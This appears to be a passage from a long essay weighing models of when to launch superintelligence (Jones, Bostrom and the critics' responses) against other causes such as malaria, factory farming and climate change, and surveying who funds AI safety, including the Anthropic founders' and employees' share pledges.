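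When that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing can't rise above a certain limit, however much consumption grows.

| γ | Best number of years to run the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
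| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year, the expected loss in the first year is 12% and nobody should start, whatever γ is. Jones says he made up both risk figures to show how sensitive the answer is to them.

People with different incomes should also disagree. When γ is 2, v = 7c − 1, where c is a person's consumption as a multiple of the American average. Someone who consumes half the average has a v of 2.5 and should want to start even at a risk of 2% a year, while someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and should refuse even at 1%.

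Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble when people adopt the AI. Suppose that success makes consumption infinite at once. With γ = 2, a year of life today has a wellbeing of 6 on a scale whose ceiling is 7, so infinite consumption would justify a risk of at most 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually bring much the same improvement without the AI. Jones calculates that this halves what the AI adds and lowers the limit to 7%. With γ = 3, the limit is 2.6%.

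With γ at 1 or below, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and the estimates that Trammell and Aschenbrenner rely on put γ above 1. If those estimates are right, wealth alone can't justify a large risk of extinction.

### Why cures count for more than wealth

Longer life could justify more risk, because an extra year doesn't lose its value the way an extra dollar does. Jones supposes that AI cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With 10% growth and γ = 2, the largest risk worth taking rises from 4.9% to 29%. With γ = 3, it rises from 1.9% to 26.5%.

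Most of this comes from the cures rather than from growth. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year on top of the death rate, so a life is worth 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.01) = 50 discounted years without the cures and 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.005) = 67 with them. Risking 50 of these years for a chance at 67 is worthwhile up to a risk of 25%, even if nobody gets richer.

If AI brings infinite consumption but no cures, discounting the welfare of future generations less lowers the highest justifiable risk from 7% to 3% when γ is 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30% to 91%. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and with little discounting those extra people account for most of the total welfare. In a simpler example, where the same number of people are born each year, doubling their lifespans justifies a risk of up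 to 50%.

I would not take the 91% as the longtermist answer, because it compares adopting the AI now with never adopting it. Someone who cares about the far future would lose little by waiting for a safer version. Jones accepts that it may be best to wait until the risk can't fall any further. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include safety progress during a pause. The first results contained a coding error. With the corrected code, released in August 2025, pausing is best in some cases.

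Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same either way. He notes that many people disagree. One reason to disagree is Growiec and Prettner's point that extinction would kill people's children too.

### Bostrom's risky operation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to a dangerous heart operation on a patient who will soon die without it. He argues that critics who compare it to Russian roulette forget that about 170,000 people die every day. His analysis takes a person-affecting view and counts only people now alive.

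The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could rejuvenate people and keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they could expect to live another 1,400. Suppose that launching it now carries a risk x of killing everyone immediately, and that the only alternative is never to launch it. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

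which is true for any x below about 97%. If life expectancy after a successful launch were only 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Both limits rise if life also gets better.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The 97% limit falls to 44% if people value future years less, at a discount rate of 3% a year. At that rate, 40 years of remaining life are worth 1 ÷ (0.025 + 0.03) = 18 years today, and 1,400 years are worth only 1 ÷ (0.0007 + 0.03) = 33.

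In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter pointed out that the same arithmetic would support killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that life expectancy rises, and there may be reasons to treat deliberately killing people differently from letting technology advance.

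### How long to wait

The choice is rarely between now and never, because safety research may lower the risk in the meantime. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r, and people die of other causes at a rate m₀, the chance that someone alive today lives to see a successful launch at time t is

e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)).

The first factor is the chance of living until the launch and the second is the chance that it goes well. Waiting pays as long as the second grows proportionally faster than the first shrinks. In other words, the chance of a safe launch must rise by a larger percentage each year than the percentage of people who die. If p is the current risk, this is true while

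p > m₀ ÷ (m₀ + r).

This version ignores the value of the years before the launch, which makes little difference when the potential gain is 1,400 years. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) had earlier analysed the same trade-off for humanity as a whole, with other existential threats in place of ordinary deaths.

Waiting a year is better than launching now only if it raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger percentage than the share of people who die that year. Bostrom sets this death rate, m₀, at 1/40, or 2.5% a year. If the risk is 10% and falls by a tenth each year, a year's wait raises the chance of a safe launch from 90% to 91%, a relative increase of only 1.1%, so launching is better even though the risk is falling faster than people die. If the risk is 50% and falls at the same rate, the chance rises from 50% to 55%, a relative increase of 10%, and waiting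 is clearly better.

The table gives the delays Bostrom finds best when the risk falls by 10% a year. Each of the last three rows adds one assumption to the row above.

| Model | Risk now: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years of life only | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
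| Risk aversion | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the best delay before launch because it shrinks the value of the extra centuries of life but barely changes the danger of dying soon. The best delay is shorter if life after the launch would be better. An early launch can be favoured whether safety progress is slow or fast. In the simplest model, with a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is zero if the risk falls by 1% a year, because waiting achieves little, and 1.7 years if it falls by 90% a year, because most of the safety work is soon done.

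In the last row, Bostrom assumes that people value additional years less the more they already have. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Under his setting, which comes from health economics, a person would refuse that coin flip but accept the same gamble once the chance of death fell below about 40%. Many people would surely refuse that too, so the row may assume too little caution.

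The best delay still leaves a high risk. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay for a risk-averse person is 8.4 years, and launching then still carries a 20.6% chance that everyone dies.

A more basic problem is that Bostrom's model overstates the deaths during a delay of a few years by a factor of more than three. It assumes a death rate of 2.5% a year, which would mean more than 200 million deaths next year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the 8.3 billion people alive. His rate is too high because he spreads deaths evenly around an average of 40 remaining years, but most people are young enough that their deaths lie decades away.

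With the real death rate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than roughly three-quarters of a percentage point. In the simplest model, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rises from 8 months to about 11 years, or slightly less if we account for the survivors growing older. The 97% limit doesn't change, since it depends only on average life expectancy. But even someone who cares only about people now alive has reason to wait much longer than Bostrom's tables suggest.

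### A pause once the system exists

Bostrom thinks a pause would be most useful after developers have built the system but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then study the actual system instead of guessing what it will be like, and use it to help with safety work. He expects rapid progress at first, followed by diminishing returns.

In one of his scenarios, the system arrives in five years and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. After that, it falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year, before the decline slows again. The best pause is 3.6 months if launching today would carry a 20% risk, and 1.3 years if it would carry a 50% risk.

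If people could also build the system sooner, the best plan at a 20% initial risk would be to build it at once and then pause for 1.3 years. They would launch four years sooner, at a risk of about 10.5% instead of 8.2%. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". However, he assumes the burst of safety progress, and the case for hurrying towards it is weaker if fewer people die in the meantime than his model implies.

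When a system can be tested, it is better to let the results decide when to launch than to fix a date in advance. Bostrom models tests that a dangerous system often fails but that can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In the five-year scenario, when people begin with no idea how dangerous the system is, such tests delay the launch by a year and a half on average and cut the risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, they bring the launch forward by two years, with slightly more risk, because people no longer delay launching a system that has passed. The tests don't help if the people in charge would launch regardless of the results.

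The best length of pause also depends on ordinary death rates. Near-superintelligent AI might make the world more dangerous by spreading bioweapons or provoking wars, which would shorten the best pause, while a breakthrough against ageing would lengthen it. If the death rate fell to 1/1,400 a year when the system arrived, the best pause in the five-year scenario would rise from 1.3 years to 6.1 years with a starting risk of 50%.

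All of this assumes somebody can choose the date. In practice, an attempt to pause might drive development into secret military programmes or to less cooperative countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI leaps ahead when it ends. A pause that comes too early could discredit later ones, and one with strict global enforcement might never end. Bostrom worries least about a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he says leads are now only a few months long, which may be too short for the pause he thinks best. The United States and China could instead agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that they comply.

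A commenter on LessWrong objects that most of these are problems with pauses that fail, and says a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms and would end only by agreement. That is fair, but a government deciding whether to try a pause can't assume it will succeed. It has to weigh the chance of a good pause against the chance of a bad one, and Bostrom gives no probability for either. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

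### Whether people want the bargain

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that people value extreme longevity nearly as much as Bostrom's calculations require. In *Full speed ahead!*, he expects that the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but a LessWrong commenter similarly argues that societies give almost no priority to making people live for centuries.

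Bostrom rejects the view that a life is complete at about 70. He suspects that people find extra years unattractive because they picture illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

The study suggests that old people want to go on living, and that most of these patients considered a year in poor health worth at least eleven-twelfths of a healthy one. For them, perfect health without longer life would justify a risk of at most about 8%. The case for accepting a much larger risk therefore depends on the added centuries of life, or on improvements that go well beyond health.

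The 97% limit also assumes that everyone gets the benefits. If only one person in ten received the treatment and the rest still had 40 years left, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the limit would fall to 77%. If only one in a hundred received it, the limit would be 25%, and nearly everyone would be taking the risk for the sake of a few. Another commenter fears outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Bostrom's models don't include such outcomes, and adding them would lower the limit further.

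Several commenters ask why superintelligence should be the only way to live longer. They suggest ordinary medical research, enhancing human intelligence, or cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later). Bostrom agrees that progress in medicine or cryonics would be a reason to wait longer for superintelligence, but he says hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and longevity research has been slow.

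He doesn't estimate how likely a breakthrough is, though one could greatly lengthen the best delay. If ordinary medicine doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the best delay in his simplest model, with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth a year, would rise from 8 months to 6.6 years. The go or no-go limit would fall only from 97% to 94%.

Häggström's other complaint is that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. A LessWrong commenter raised the related worry that a planner would overrule people's preferences. Bostrom answered that a patient makes the final decision about surgery, but analysing the options can still inform that decision.

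That answers the charge that the analysis itself is paternalistic, but it also shows where the comparison with surgery fails, because a patient risks only their own life, while a company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's. Bostrom himself shows that people's interests conflict. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than young people who are healthy and comfortable. Averaging over all these people's interests doesn't settle who should decide.

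### Counting future people

The most common objection is that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose importance he did much to establish. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing the person-affecting analysis first and leaving the impersonal one for later. One LessWrong commenter compares the person-affecting view to the outlook of a sociopath who would kill anyone to avoid dying.

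Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible position, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. He also argues that governments act more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. His conclusion about speed is less of a reversal than it seems, because *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to his 2014 book, already records the argument that a person-affecting view favours speed.

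Even a little concern for future people can delay the best launch date by years. A reader recalculated the simplest model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait before launch grows from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch falls from about 19% to 6%.

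On a fully impersonal view, ordinary deaths during the delay hardly matter compared with the whole future. The relevant background hazard is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Say this chance is 0.1% a year, and the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year (a continuous rate of 0.105). Waiting then improves humanity's odds of survival until the AI risk reaches 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.105), or about 0.9%, which takes 29 years. Humanity's chance of surviving both dangers would be about 96%, compared with 81% if it launched AI after 8 months.

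Safety research might not keep up that pace for three decades. If it lowered the risk by only 2% a year, waiting would still be worthwhile on the impersonal view until the risk fell below about 5%, whereas in Bostrom's simplest model it would stop being worthwhile once the risk fell to 54%.

The impersonal answer is much more sensitive to the chance that a pause becomes permanent. Never building superintelligence could forfeit most of what humanity might achieve, so someone who takes the impersonal view should add that chance to the background hazard. If each year of delay carried a 1% chance of a permanent ban, and such a ban were as bad as extinction, the best delay would fall from 29 years to about 7.

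## AI catastrophe against other causes

Governments and AI companies decide how long to wait for superintelligence. Most people who worry about it face smaller decisions, such as where to give money or what to do for a living, and their alternatives to AI include malaria, factory farming and climate change.

People give two reasons for prioritizing AI risk over other causes, and often don't distinguish between them. The first is that AI risk matters more than other problems, so a dollar or a year of work does more good there. The second is that advanced AI makes other work largely pointless, because it will soon either solve the remaining problems or kill everyone. Someone can accept the first reason and still think bednets are an excellent use of money, but if the second is true, money spent on bednets is nearly wasted.

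### Poverty, animals, climate and pandemics

80,000 Hours started with global poverty in 2009, moved on to factory farming and then to existential risks, and now ranks AI first. The table compares five problems, mostly using 80,000 Hours' figures. The two risk figures are Ord's estimates for the next century.

| Problem | Scale | Money each year | What more money could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
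| Extreme poverty | 800 million people | under $200 billion in government aid | save a child for about $3,000 |
| Factory farming | about a trillion animals a year | about $400 million in donations | keep about 12 hens out of cages for $1 |
| Climate change | probably 2–3°C of warming | $6–10 billion in donations | make clean energy cheaper, as subsidies did for solar panels |
| Engineered pandemics | 3% risk of existential catastrophe | less than a tenth of what climate change gets | pay for safer research and monitoring of wastewater |
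| AI catastrophe | 10% risk of existential catastrophe | about $1.8 billion in donations in 2026 | unknown, since guesses differ about 800-fold |

Work on poverty has the best record, and nobody can point to anything comparable for work on AI risk. Yearly deaths from diarrhoea have fallen by 3 million over five decades, largely thanks to cheap treatments such as oral rehydration. Wars and political famines killed about 2 million people a year on average in the twentieth century, so 80,000 Hours concludes that the fight against infectious disease saved more lives than world peace would have.

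The figure for hens comes from a campaign that spent about $85 million over ten years persuading hundreds of companies to stop using eggs from caged birds. It has spared about a billion hens from cages, at 8.5 cents each. The $3,000 that saves a child from malaria would therefore spare about 35,000 hens. Donors choosing between the two have to judge whether 35,000 lives in cramped cages are worse than one child's early death, and more data on costs would not settle that.

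80,000 Hours ranks climate change below AI because most of the Earth would stay habitable even in the worst official scenarios, with 6°C of warming. If climate change cut world income by 30% while growth otherwise continued at 2.5% a year, people in 75 years would still be 4.2 times as rich as today, instead of six times. But the harm would be uneven. With 5°C of warming, wheat yields in temperate regions would probably rise by about 18%, while maize yields near the equator would fall by about 24%, which could cause famine there. Deaths from famine would matter to a donor who counts only people now alive, however small the existential risk from climate change is.

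Engineered pandemics are more like AI, because they too might kill everyone. Ord thinks they are about a third as dangerous as AI. The two problems also overlap, since a network that detects new pathogens early would help whether or not an attacker had used AI.

Comparing AI with malaria also means comparing deaths at different ages. Bednets mostly save young children, while an AI catastrophe would kill mostly adults. In 2010 Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that an adult's death was perhaps two or three times as bad as an infant's. That weighting would make AI work two or three times as attractive compared with bednets, whereas counting years of life lost favours bednets. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, cited Amodei's remark among the "insane beliefs" of people at Anthropic. But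 anyone who divides money between causes makes some judgement of this kind, even if they don't put a number on it.

The harms AI already does are many separate problems, from biased algorithms to lost jobs, so they don't fit in one row of the table. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated some of them alongside more extreme dangers. They gave false or misleading information an average severity of 3.44 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.49 for AI with dangerous capabilities. They put the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 at 12.8% for false information and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. But $100 billion of damage again counts as catastrophic, so these percentages are of little use for ranking causes.

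### Whether AI makes other work pointless

The claim that AI undercuts other causes has three versions. The optimistic one is that aligned superintelligence will cure malaria and replace meat, so there is no need to work on these causes now. The pessimistic one is that misaligned AI will kill everyone, including the children whom charities have saved. The third is that AI will change the world so unpredictably that today's plans will soon be obsolete, so donors should save their money until things settle down.

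The case for bednets holds even if AI soon ends malaria, because ending it in 2031 would not help a child who dies of it in 2027. People who are optimistic about AI should value bednets more than others do. If Bostrom is right that those who live to see a successful superintelligence could expect another 1,400 years of life, keeping a child alive until it arrives is worth far more than the ordinary lifetime that charities count.

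A research project on how a poor country should build up its health system over the next twenty years could be very useful if AI takes that long to transform medicine and the economy. If the transformation comes next year, the recommendations will no longer fit the country. This timing hardly affects the value of a bednet, but it matters a lot for the project because all the project's benefits come late.

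Some projects become more valuable as AI advances. At present, the main obstacle to making a biological weapon is knowing how, so restricting the sale of ingredients reduces the danger only a little. If AI supplies the knowledge, getting the ingredients becomes the main obstacle, and the restrictions matter much more.

Factory farming is a harder case. AI might design a way to grow meat without animals at a fraction of the present price, and investors could then build many plants at once. But people have been slow to accept meat substitutes, and meat companies can also use AI to make farms more profitable. An AI aligned with what most people now want would not necessarily object to factory farms. Campaigns to change the law may be the only way to end factory farming if people don't choose food on price alone. If they do, the campaigns will be unnecessary after a few years, though they will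 have kept hens out of cages in the meantime.

Inventing a cure isn't enough, even when nobody opposes it. Effective treatments for HIV already exist, but the United States has withdrawn much of the money and organisation that delivered them. By one estimate, such political failures will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030 that better drugs would not prevent.

The pessimistic version needs a very high risk to work. Say a child saved from malaria would otherwise live another 60 years, and AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone ten years from now. The child can then expect

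0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 55 more years.

The risk of AI catastrophe reduces the expected value of saving the child by about 8%. If the risk were 50%, saving the child would still add an expected 35 years of life, more than half the value without the risk. The gain would fall to 15 years only if the risk were 90%. Nuclear war would also undo most of what charities achieve, but few people conclude that everyone should drop other work to prevent it.

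Organisations that stop working until the effects of AI are clearer lose experienced staff. The argument for waiting also applies to AI safety, since research on today's systems may be useless for those of 2030. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1951 that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human life extinct, civilisation back in barbarism or the world under a single government. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy continued to matter. Someone who had given up all other work in 1951 would have wasted fifty years, though AI may well prove more disruptive than nuclear weapons.

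A defender of AI work can make the weaker claim that AI removes only part of another project's value, for example 70%. That would change a donor's choice only if the project was otherwise no more than about three times as good as the AI work. Guesses about how much risk $1 billion would remove differ by a factor of about 800, so the donor's choice will usually depend on those guesses rather than on this loss of value. The loss matters more for choosing among the other causes, where it favours projects that pay off within a few years.

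### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics think campaigns about extinction do harm by distracting from problems such as biased algorithms, loss of privacy and deepfakes. The science journal *Nature* took this position in a June 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, mentions discussions of extinction risk in the White House and Downing Street ahead of that November's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

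Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the critics' argument in two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they call for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to aim their laws at AI that doesn't exist yet.
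2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

The part about investment is weak. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew almost eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, but Swoboda and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it both attracted investors and frightened people. More investment could in any case pay for work on present harms as well as future ones. Their objection is a good one even though Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

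Their answer about executives is less convincing. They note that academics, politicians and many others also signed a well-known 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, but a long list of signatures doesn't show whose advice legislators took afterwards.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, most of them American and 1,500 British. Each treatment group saw five headlines with short introductions, about either existential risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across topics.

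The headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table compares ratings of present harms between people who saw these headlines and the control group.

| Rating of present harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
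| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The fall of 0.42 is the only sign of distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, and the larger third experiment showed no such fall. Only the increase of 0.18 was clearly more than chance. Regardless of what they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than an existential catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

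These experiments are good, but they address a narrow question. Five headlines may affect people less than years of news coverage. Participants also rated each danger separately, so they could call all of them serious, whereas a minister with one bill to pass or a fixed budget has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the results are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to official agendas, funding and regulation. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

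The charge that concern about extinction distracts from problems such as biased algorithms is doubtful for private donations. Much of the money for AI safety comes from people whose other causes are global health, animal welfare and pandemics, so if they lost interest in extinction, they would be more likely to buy bednets than to fund work on algorithmic bias. The charge is more plausible for legislation, because parliaments have limited time. Thorstad's example of a backlash against all AI regulation concerns legislation, but a study of bills and budgets would be needed to show how common such cases are.

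*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does today can make other existential risks worse. If so, some work on present harms also reduces existential risk, though the paper doesn't estimate by how much.

### Where the public ranks AI

Voters seem to worry about present harms without being reminded of them. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments were most concerned about ethical problems, bias, misinformation and lost jobs, and remained so after reading about AI catastrophe. According to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, concern about AI consistently outweighs excitement in American polls, though many people say they feel both equally when pollsters offer that option.

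None of this establishes where AI catastrophe ranks against poverty or climate change. Young people routinely name climate change as the world's most pressing problem, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2026 Common Dreams reported that 68% of American voters supported a bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to pause AI. But someone might support a pause to protect jobs, and poll respondents don't have to give anything up to express support. It would be more informative to ask people how they would divide a fixed sum between AI safety, malaria, climate change and pandemics.

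### Who pays for AI safety

Donors now give AI safety far more than Shulman and Thornley's figure of under $100 million a year. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mostly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The table shows rough estimates for the main funders, some of which define AI safety broadly.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
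| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | nothing | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

With a few smaller funds, this comes to roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, although some money may be counted twice because funders give through one another. The Longview figure is double what it moved in the first half of the year.

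The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from the software developer Jaan Tallinn, used to support a wider range of work. In 2025 about $29 million of its $34 million went to AI and about $2.5 million to biosecurity. Work on all other global catastrophic risks, including nuclear war, received about $160,000 in total.

Donations are only part of the spending. Governments pay for research and testing through bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and AI companies employ their own safety researchers. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps safety research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. This overlap makes company spending on safety hard to count, since research that stops a model from deceiving its users also makes the model easier to sell.

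By any estimate, AI safety gets very little money compared with AI development. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures in Fortune's October article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. Not all of that is for AI, but it is about $400 for every dollar donors expected to give to AI safety. The ratio indicates how fast the systems that researchers must make safe are growing, but it is a poor guide to how much money safety needs, because a data centre costs billions and a good idea about alignment may cost one researcher's salary.

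### The money from Anthropic

Anthropic's sale of shares to the public on 19 November 2026 could change these figures completely. The company's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values at $112 billion at the offer price of $83. They hold about 1.69 billion shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes the pledge's value by $1.35 billion. According to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026), the shares opened at $111.50 and dropped below $83 five days later, which cut the pledge's value on paper by about $39 billion before any of it had been given away.

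Anthropic's share filing describes its founders' giving pledges as voluntary and revocable and does not specify the recipients or timing, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The $80 billion figure in the title is based on an earlier, lower share price.

Anthropic's employees are also giving away shares. The company adds three shares for every one given by longer-serving staff and one for every one given by newer staff. About half of employees take part. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports an estimate by the news site TechCrunch of about $23 billion in staff pledges and $53 billion from the company. Anthropic has put another 5% of its shares, worth about $80 billion at $95 each, into a Public Benefit Fund. With the founders' pledge included, roughly a fifth of the company is due to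 go to public purposes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

Nobody knows how much of this money will reach AI safety. The Public Benefit Fund may not contribute much, since Anthropic runs its safety research outside the fund and gives AI's effects on workers as an example of what the fund could address. Amodei has similarly explained his own pledge by arguing that people who grow rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences.

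The staff are more likely to support AI safety, and TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of their money will go to it and to organisations linked to effective altruism. Infobae, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that at least 50 current and former employees have pledged a tenth of their income to charity through Giving What We Can. When the pledge began in 2009 it was for fighting extreme poverty, but since 2014 signatories have been able to support any cause that improves the lives of others. The three founders who signed it, Amodei, Tom Brown and Jack Clark, could fulfil it by funding vaccines, animal welfare or AI safety.

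Charities in all these fields are getting ready. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has been arranging a supply of cheap mobile phones to reach many more households. In July Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for global health. At least one founder plans to donate to Trump Accounts, an American savings programme for children, so not all the money will follow effective altruism's priorities. KSL notes that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

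Money from an AI company is awkward for anyone whose job is to judge that company. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives, while Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts them, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, thinks PauseAI, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful systems, is unlikely to receive much of the Anthropic employees' money. Even donations with no improper conditions can influence a field, because groups that share the donors' outlook grow and the others don't.

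### Whether AI safety is still neglected

A $1 million donation would have increased a yearly AI safety budget of $100 million by 1%, but it increases one of $1.8 billion by only 0.06%. By 80,000 Hours' method, the donation now does about one-eighteenth as much good if tractability is unchanged.

This could change a donor's choice. Greaves and MacAskill guess that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk. If so, a donor who counts only people now alive should prefer AI work to saving children when the risk is above 0.4%. If that guess was right for a field with $100 million a year, an eighteenfold fall in effectiveness would raise the threshold to about 7%, above the median of 5% in Grace's survey. AI's advantage over pandemics as a cause has narrowed too. If AI is about three times as dangerous, it was a much better choice when it received less money than pandemics did. That advantage has gone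 if AI now receives several times as much, unless money also reduces the risk from AI more effectively than the risk from pandemics.

An eighteenfold fall is probably too pessimistic. Researchers can now study systems that resemble the dangerous ones, which they could only imagine a decade ago, and AI can do some of the research itself. The method also assumes that the problem stays the same size while the budget grows, but many people think the danger from AI has become greater or at least nearer. Even so, a donor can no longer assume that AI safety is short of money because it was in 2020.

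AI safety could soon have more money than it can use. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026), a model posted on a forum for discussion, looks only at gifts from Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI. In its main scenario, yearly funding for AI safety rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, of which the field could spend only $0.92 billion well. The field would not catch up with its funding until 2033, and by then about $20 billion would have had to wait or go elsewhere.

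The jump depends on guesses about how much of their wealth donors will give and how much of that will go to safety. The $0.92 billion limit is also hard to reconcile with the $1.8 billion that funders expected to give in 2026, unless about half of that is going to projects outside PierreChuzeville's stricter definition of AI safety, or funders are already giving more than the field can use well. Still, the general point is sound, because donors can increase funding much faster than the field can add experienced researchers.

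80,000 Hours estimates that only about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, while Anthropic alone has 5,300 employees. For many other AI risks, including serious ones such as a small group using AI to seize power, it puts the number in the tens. AI safety can therefore be short of people even when it has plenty of money, so someone choosing a career has better reason to consider it neglected than a donor does.

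Donors can still find funding gaps. Organisations that refuse money from AI companies, or oppose what the companies are doing, will gain little from Anthropic's wealth and may need other supporters more than before. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens, reasoned in December 2025 that if a lot of money is about to reach the charities he cares about, a dollar is worth more to them before that money arrives. By that reasoning, a small donor to AI safety would do more good by giving before spring 2027, when Anthropic's employees can start to sell their shares.

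## Preventing catastrophe or improving the future that survives

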